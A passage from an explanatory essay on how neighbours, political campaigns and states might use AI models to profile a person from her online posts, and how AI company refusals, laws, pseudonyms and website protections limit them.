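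### Casual users, campaigns and states

A neighbour who is curious about Ruth's politics is the easiest person to stop, because they probably won't install another model if ChatGPT refuses. Ruth can also help protect herself by using a different username on each site and by deleting old posts, since casual users rarely have an archive to search.

Campaigns have more reason to look for another tool, but they also have more to lose. Their staff might talk to a journalist, and American candidates have to report their spending, which is how the Post found the 39. A campaign that switches from ChatGPT to a downloaded model no longer has to follow OpenAI's rules. It is still bound by the law on profiling in the EU, but it may not be in the United States. Websites can do more there by making posts hard to copy in bulk, since a campaign can't use a model to profile Ruth from posts it doesn't have.

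A state with its own models can ignore AI companies' policies. The users linked to Chinese government entities lost access to ChatGPT, but they could use Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Refusals by AI companies still matter when a government wants the most capable models and has none of its own. The companies then have to decide which exceptions to grant, and the people whose posts the government wants to read usually have no say in the contract. A separate username protects Ruth from the state only as long as the website can refuse to reveal who is behind it, and rewriting her posts won't hide a donation or party membership that the state can look up.
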